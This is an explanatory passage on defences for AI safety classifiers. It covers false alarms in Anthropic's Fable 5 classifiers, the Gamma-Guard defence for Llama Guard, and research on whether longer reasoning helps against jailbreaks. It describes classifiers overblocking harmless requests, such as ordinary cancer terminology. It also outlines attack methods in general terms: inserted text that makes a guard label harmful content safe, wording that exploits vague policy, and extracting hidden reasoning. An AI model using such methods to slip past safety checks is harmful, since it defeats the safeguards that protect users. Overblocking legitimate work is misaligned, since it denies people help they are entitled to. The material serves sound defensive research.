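Anthropic's later deployment of Claude Fable 5 shows how much more cautious classifiers can disrupt harmless use. It set the classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a much larger safety margin than in any earlier launch. According to ilsoftware.it's *Claude Fable 5*, the company said at the launch in June 2026 that fewer than 5% of sessions would trigger the safeguards. That figure includes justified alarms and counts whole sessions, so it can't be compared with 0.05% of requests. An immunologist reported that ordinary cancer terminology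 set off the safeguards. Anthropic also told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers for requests about developing AI.

Anthropic reduced the harm of false alarms by sending most blocked requests to a less capable model instead of refusing them. It also retrained the biology classifier, which now blocks 85% fewer harmless requests than at launch, according to Punto Informatico's *Fable 5*. Without the original false-alarm rate, it is unclear how many harmless requests the classifier still blocks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the less capable model. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, and acknowledges that false alarms remain in both.

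#### Small classifiers and reasoning classifiers

Some developers have built classifiers that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) compares this approach with a 395-million-parameter encoder that reads the text once and gives only a label. The reasoning classifier was about 100 times slower. When the researchers corrupted 30% of the encoder's training labels, its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, was still 80.56. The paper calls the encoder robust because of this result, but the test measured tolerance of training errors, not resistance to an attacker.

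### Gamma-Guard, a borderline case

An attacker can also target the classifier itself by adding text that makes it label harmful content as safe. *Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence of the same name for Meta's Llama Guard classifiers. The defence corrects the embeddings such text produces, but it needs a short round of adversarial fine-tuning, so it only partly belongs with defences that avoid adversarial training.

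The classifier's own weights stay fixed. A small added network, called an adapter, calculates a correction Δ(x) for each embedding x, and the classifier receives

x + γ·Δ(x)

γ starts close to zero, so the classifier at first behaves as it did before. Training then adjusts γ and the adapter on 300 clean and 300 attacked examples. Other components adjust the attention between tokens and smooth the hidden states in the early layers. Together they increase the number of parameters by less than 0.1% and the time per prediction by about 2%.

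Lv and colleagues summarise the result as a rise in accuracy under attack from at most 5% to about 95%, with a loss of 8 points on clean data. Averages of their detailed results over twelve attacks are more mixed:

| Test set | Classifier | Under attack, original | Under attack, Gamma-Guard | Clean, original | Clean, Gamma-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% | 94.2% | 100% | 92% |
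| BeaverTails | Llama Guard 2 | 5.2% | 95.1% | 100% | 94% |
| XSTest | Llama Guard 3 | 2.0% | 92.3% | 100% | 92% |
| XSTest | Llama Guard 2 | 14.8% | 84.4% | 100% | 94% |
| AdvBench | Llama Guard 3 | 22.2% | 86.8% | 100% | 92% |
| AdvBench | Llama Guard 2 | 1.0% | 77.8% | 100% | 94% |

Gamma-Guard's average accuracy under attack is about 95% only on BeaverTails. On AdvBench, its accuracy under individual attacks ranged from 66% to 100%. The gains are still very large, and bigger than those of STShield, an earlier defence that the researchers adapted for comparison. On Llama Guard 3, STShield averaged 69% to 72% under attack, but its clean accuracy, at 93% to 98%, was slightly higher than Gamma-Guard's.

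The original classifier's perfect clean score on every test set is suspicious. The researchers may have kept only texts that it labelled correctly, or used its own answers as the correct labels. In either case, every answer that Gamma-Guard changed would add to the loss of 6 to 8 points, and correcting the original classifier's mistakes could not reduce it. The type of error behind the loss also depends on the test set. AdvBench contains only harmful requests, so an error there is a harmful request that the classifier missed, not a false alarm.

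The test used the same broad kinds of attack as fine-tuning (added strings, swapped words and rewritten sentences), so Gamma-Guard may do worse against attacks unlike its training examples. A loss of clean accuracy this large would also be hard to accept in a system that checks every conversation. Even a 1% false-alarm rate on harmless requests would be 20 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's final system.

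### More reasoning before the answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it can use them to check whether a request conflicts with its instructions. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this on two of the company's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. They let the models reason for longer, without adversarial training for the tasks or information about the type of attack. Robustness improved across a variety of attacks, and in many cases the attack success rate approached zero as reasoning increased.

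More reasoning did not reliably help, however, with requests to misuse the model when the rules left room for interpretation. An attacker's wrong answer to a mathematics problem remains wrong however long the model thinks, but whether a request breaks a policy can be a matter of judgement. If the rules leave that question open, longer reasoning cannot settle it, and an attacker can look for wording that the policy seems to allow.

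Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, also became more robust when made to reason for longer, but only if the attacker could not see the reasoning. When the attacker could see it, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

Suppose each step of reasoning independently has a 0.1% chance of containing something harmful. The chance that at least one step does is 9.5% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000, even if the final answer is a refusal. Hiding the reasoning helps, but Wu and Xiang warn that models remain vulnerable if they use tools while they reason or if an attacker can extract the hidden text.

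Unlike the other defences, longer reasoning often improves ordinary performance, especially in mathematics and programming. However, it takes more computation and time. A model that normally writes a 300-token answer generates 11 times as much text if it first reasons for 3,000 tokens. This applies to every request, although a company that already uses a reasoning model for its accuracy needs extra computation only for any further reasoning.

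The benefit of longer reasoning also depends on the model. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that reasoning helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data, because the model can still recognise and follow its safety instructions. In tests that included attacks on images, extra reasoning improved robustness most in models that were already robust, for instance through adversarial training. Less robust models also gained when the researchers limited how far an attack could change the input. Longer reasoning may therefore work better alongside adversarial training than in place of it.
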